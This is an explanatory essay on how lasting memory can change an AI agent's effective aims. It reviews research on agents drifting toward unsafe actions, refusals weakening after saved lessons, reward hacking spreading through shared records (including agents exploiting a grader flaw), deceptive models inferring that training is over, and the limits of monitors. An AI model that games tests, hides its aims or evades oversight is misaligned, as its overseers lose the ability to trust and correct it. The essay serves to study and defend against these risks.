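An objective that points to information takes up less room in the weights because the system can look up the details, while a built-in objective saves time because there is nothing to look up or work out. During training, a system that carries notes from one run to the next may work out what the training process rewards before many small updates have changed its own aim. Hubinger and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

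### A refund policy learned in two ways

Suppose a shop wants its assistant to refund purchases up to 30 days old. The shop could fine-tune a model on thousands of past decisions until the model applies the limit without being given the rule. Or it could take a model that already follows whatever policy is in its context and give it a page stating the rule.

| Event | Rule in the weights | Rule on a page |
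|---|---|---|
| The shop shortens the limit to 14 days | The assistant allows 30 days until someone retrains it | The assistant applies the new limit once someone edits the page |
| Someone types 300 instead of 30 | A mistake on the page has no effect, but one in the training examples is hard to find and remove | The assistant refunds purchases that are nearly ten months old |
| The page fails to load | No effect | The assistant has to guess |
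| A case comes up that the rule doesn't cover | The assistant extends whatever pattern it found in past decisions, perhaps the wrong one | The assistant interprets the wording, using general knowledge from its weights |

Both assistants normally give the same answers. Changing the page would distinguish them, as in the replacement test from the first section, but an assistant that follows the page only while it expects the shop to check would also pass.

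The weights also have to determine which text counts as policy. The assistant's own notes might record that customers give five stars after a refund. A model that aims for good ratings may treat this fact as a reason to give refunds, even though it isn't a rule.

### New beliefs with the same weights

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that what an agent learns in use can change its effective aims even if its weights stay the same, because its beliefs determine how an aim applies. A child who learns that meat comes from killing animals may become vegetarian without caring about animals any more than before. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AI systems are people, and save that conclusion to memory. The wording of its aim would stay the same, but the aim would apply to many more beings.

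Herd expects developers to give agents memory because a worker who can't learn on the job is of limited use. It would be hard to block only the harmful lessons, since an agent can learn from experience both where to file a report and how to hide an action. Herd also thinks that an agent that reflects on its notes might settle into a stable set of values, good or bad. Herd acknowledged that the evidence in April 2025 was thin, consisting mainly of anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and about strange conversations between models, and called for proper experiments.

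### Rare reasoning in a shared memory

Later that year, Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* described how such a change could spread when many copies of a model share a long-term memory. Most copies behave well, but occasionally one concludes that its developer treats AI systems badly, and it leaves a note to influence later copies. Some of those copies agree and write more notes, until a rare line of thought becomes common. Aims that concern long-term influence are more likely to spread this way, because they give a copy a reason to write such notes that it would not have if it only wanted to finish its current task.

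Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this risk "currently speculative". In the comments on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a critic argued that text memories are unlikely to turn a well-behaved model into a schemer, one that secretly works against its developers. The critic reasoned that the weights stay the same and that the pressures deciding which notes survive are milder than those in training, and expected careless work or cheating to spread before any desire for power. The reply was that long-term plans come more naturally in deployment, where a copy's work lasts and later copies continue it. The critic partly agreed, but still doubted that plain-text notes would be enough.

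The two arguments rest on several premises, and the evidence for them varies.

| Premise | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers will give agents lasting memory | Already true of many products |
| Stored text can change behaviour while the weights stay fixed | Strong, from several controlled experiments |
| Harmful lessons are hard to separate from useful ones | Some: simple defences help but leave much of the problem |
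| Behaviour can spread between agents through shared records | Good for cheating on tests, weak for broader aims |
| A rare line of thought can grow into a lasting aim across many copies | No clear example |

### Agents that change as their notes accumulate

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After debating moral dilemmas and questions about safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Reading and online research had less effect. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts and on 10.8% after researching a topic online. For GPT-5, these figures were 13.5% and 1.7%.

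The models' actions changed too, though not always by the same amount as their stated views. After online research, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its stated view in 9.5% of cases and its choice of action in 23.6%. The debates on safety used requests that one model had accepted and another had refused, so their results probably overstate how easily a model gives up a firm position. The experiment took place within a single context, so it doesn't show that such changes last.

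Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how an agent's saved lessons affected its refusal of harmful requests. The agent, built on a large Qwen coding model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down useful strategies. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them. The comparison agent had no notes, rather than unrelated notes of the same length, so some of the fall may come from the extra text.

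The same researchers also wrote records of past actions, and the feedback on those actions, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent advised someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. None of the models behaved this way without the records.

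They then simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved well until about round 60, when its unsafe responses suddenly increased. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. This single experience caused the same failure as in the shop example.

### Separating memory from other causes

An agent may fail more often over time because its tasks get harder, even if its memory has no effect. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) used emails from Enron, an energy company heading for collapse, and found that agents with and without memory both failed more often as the emails became more sensitive.

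The researchers therefore froze copies of an agent's memory at regular intervals and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it save anything new. They counted an unsafe response as a failure only if the same model had responded safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. In a simulated medical practice and a university office, failure rates rose to 30–50% for memory designs that searched widely through old material, but often stayed at 10–20% for a design that favoured recent items. Most of the rise remained when they shuffled the order of past interactions, so it came mainly from what the memory contained. They chose requests likely to cause trouble, so these aren't failure rates for ordinary use.

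Many of the failures were mistakes about where information belonged, such as answering one patient with details from another's records, and don't show that the agent's aims had changed. A second experiment is closer to Herd's concern. Agents with access to a computer had saved a routine that would reveal passwords or similar secrets if they followed it carelessly. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated notes. The agents revealed the secrets more often as the notes grew, in all seven combinations of model and software tested. However, each test had only 20 requests, so GPT-5.4's final rates of 10% and 30% on two platforms differ by only four cases.

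Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, controlled better for the mere presence of notes by comparing memories of a user's preferences with neutral memories of the same length and style. In one of their 105 scenarios, a user who likes to skim novels asks an agent to merge a large product catalogue, and the agent chooses a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one. Across eight models, 38–83% of the important settings changed for the worse with the preferences in memory, compared with 5–12% with the neutral memories.

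These scenarios are worst cases, because an automated process had refined them to maximize the effect. Shared words such as "quick" also caused part of the effect. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove these words, Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, but GPT-5.4 showed only 41%. In an open Llama model, the preferences moved the internal vectors in the same direction as explicit instructions to behave that way. A stored fact about a person can therefore work much like an instruction, even in an unrelated task.

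### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with released models whose weights stayed fixed. The agents were given programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail, and were forbidden to write code just to pass it. When working alone, 7% of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had passed, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer marked nearly every cheat as rejected, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

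The effect spread more readily than it lasted. Agents that had seen a successful cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. The agents seem to have copied the example in front of them more than they adopted a lasting aim.

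Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*) trained small models until they cheated, then showed the code they wrote to other models. After seeing ten examples from one of these small models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, by contrast, the OpenAI models copied cheats, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where a teammate's cheat had passed. So models can resist bad examples, but resistance in one setting is weak evidence of resistance in another.

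Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should grow or die out. Let x be the small share of cheats among the programs that pass. Each agent sees k of these programs, so its chance of seeing one cheat is about kx. If θ is the probability that it then cheats, and u the probability that an agent without such examples passes, the next share of cheats is approximately

(kθ / u) × x

With k = 5, θ = 0.1 and u = 0.4, the share grows by a factor of 1.25 at each step. On an easier task with u = 0.8, the factor is 0.625 and cheating dies out. In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left. Similarly, in Redwood Research's scenario, a rare note spreads only if it leads, on average, to more than one further note.

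The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a less controlled case at Google DeepMind. A group of 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematics problems when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

There is less evidence that broader attitudes spread. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, agents given repetitive tasks sometimes became more doubtful about the system they worked in, and passed this attitude on when researchers asked them to write instructions for future agents. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers planted an idea in one agent, which spread it to others by message and saved it in files that outlasted the conversation. The idea did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas. Researchers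 supplied an important step in both studies, by requesting the instructions in the first and planting the idea in the second. So far, cheating has spread much more clearly than any long-term aim, as Redwood Research's critic expected.

People can also tamper with memory on purpose, by getting an assistant to save a false note that affects its later conversations.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

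These results expose a gap in how developers evaluate models. Before release, developers usually test the weights with an empty memory. After months of use, the model has the same weights but also draws on notes written since the test, which differ for each user or company. In the customer-service simulation, a safety test at round 50 would have found nothing wrong.

A developer can test a system before release by filling its memory with artificial notes, but Redwood Research points out that this doesn't reproduce the long process by which some notes survive and influence later ones. A deceptive system would be even harder to test. Hubinger and colleagues list a larger store of memories among the clues from which such a system could infer that training is over.

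Testing therefore has to continue during use. A developer could regularly copy real memories, with users' permission, and give the model the same requests with each copy, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did. Running the requests without memory would show whether the notes had caused a failure. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* proposes testing for problems that arise or spread after release. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations.

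Software can also check what an agent retrieves from memory before the agent answers. A monitor built by Al-Tawaha and colleagues caught 97–98% of the failures caused by memory in two simulated offices. But judging by its reported scores, roughly half its warnings were false alarms.

### Notes that people can read and reset

One reply to Herd is that problems in text memory are unusually easy to deal with, because people can read the notes, delete them or restore an earlier version. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes measuring how far a memory has drifted from a trusted reference copy. Redwood Research suggests using a copy of the model without long-term memory to monitor the one that has it, although the monitor may lack the context to recognise a bad action.

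Changes to an agent's weights are harder to undo than changes to its notes. Deleting the notes restores the original model, since its weights never changed. Shao and colleagues also studied models that kept training on tasks they had generated themselves. The models gradually became less safe, even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

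But resetting a memory also removes the useful lessons, and reading it may not reveal the problem. A reviewer would see nothing dangerous in a note that someone skims novels. The danger comes from how the model applies the note to another task, which depends on its weights.

Better training could therefore help, as could clearer instructions about how to use notes. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

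### Principles in text or in the weights

The strongest reason to keep an AI system's principles in readable text is that people can inspect and amend them. A developer can publish the text, record every change, and give different companies different rules without training a separate model for each.

However, an agent can lose a text or fail to follow it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that when software compresses a long history, it may drop the safety rules given at the beginning, because they seem irrelevant until someone breaks them. In Vaid's experiments, every agent had the rule against cheating in its instructions, but many followed a teammate's example instead. Anyone who can edit the text can also control the system's aims, and that may include the agent.

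Principles in the weights still apply when notes in memory are missing or misleading. But they are harder to inspect than notes, and training may teach something slightly different from what the developer intended. If the model then hides the difference, Hubinger and colleagues expect further training to do little to correct its real aim, because that aim no longer affects its behaviour.

I think it makes sense to train in a few general dispositions, such as honesty and caution, along with a sense of which texts have authority, and to keep detailed and changeable rules on pages the agent can't edit. Training tends to divide facts in a similar way, with the weights holding what is useful everywhere and for a long time. This approach works only if the model can tell a rule from a record of what has worked. The shop could test this by giving its assistant the 30-day policy and a year of notes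 about customers who were delighted with late refunds, then asking it to refund a purchase from six weeks ago.
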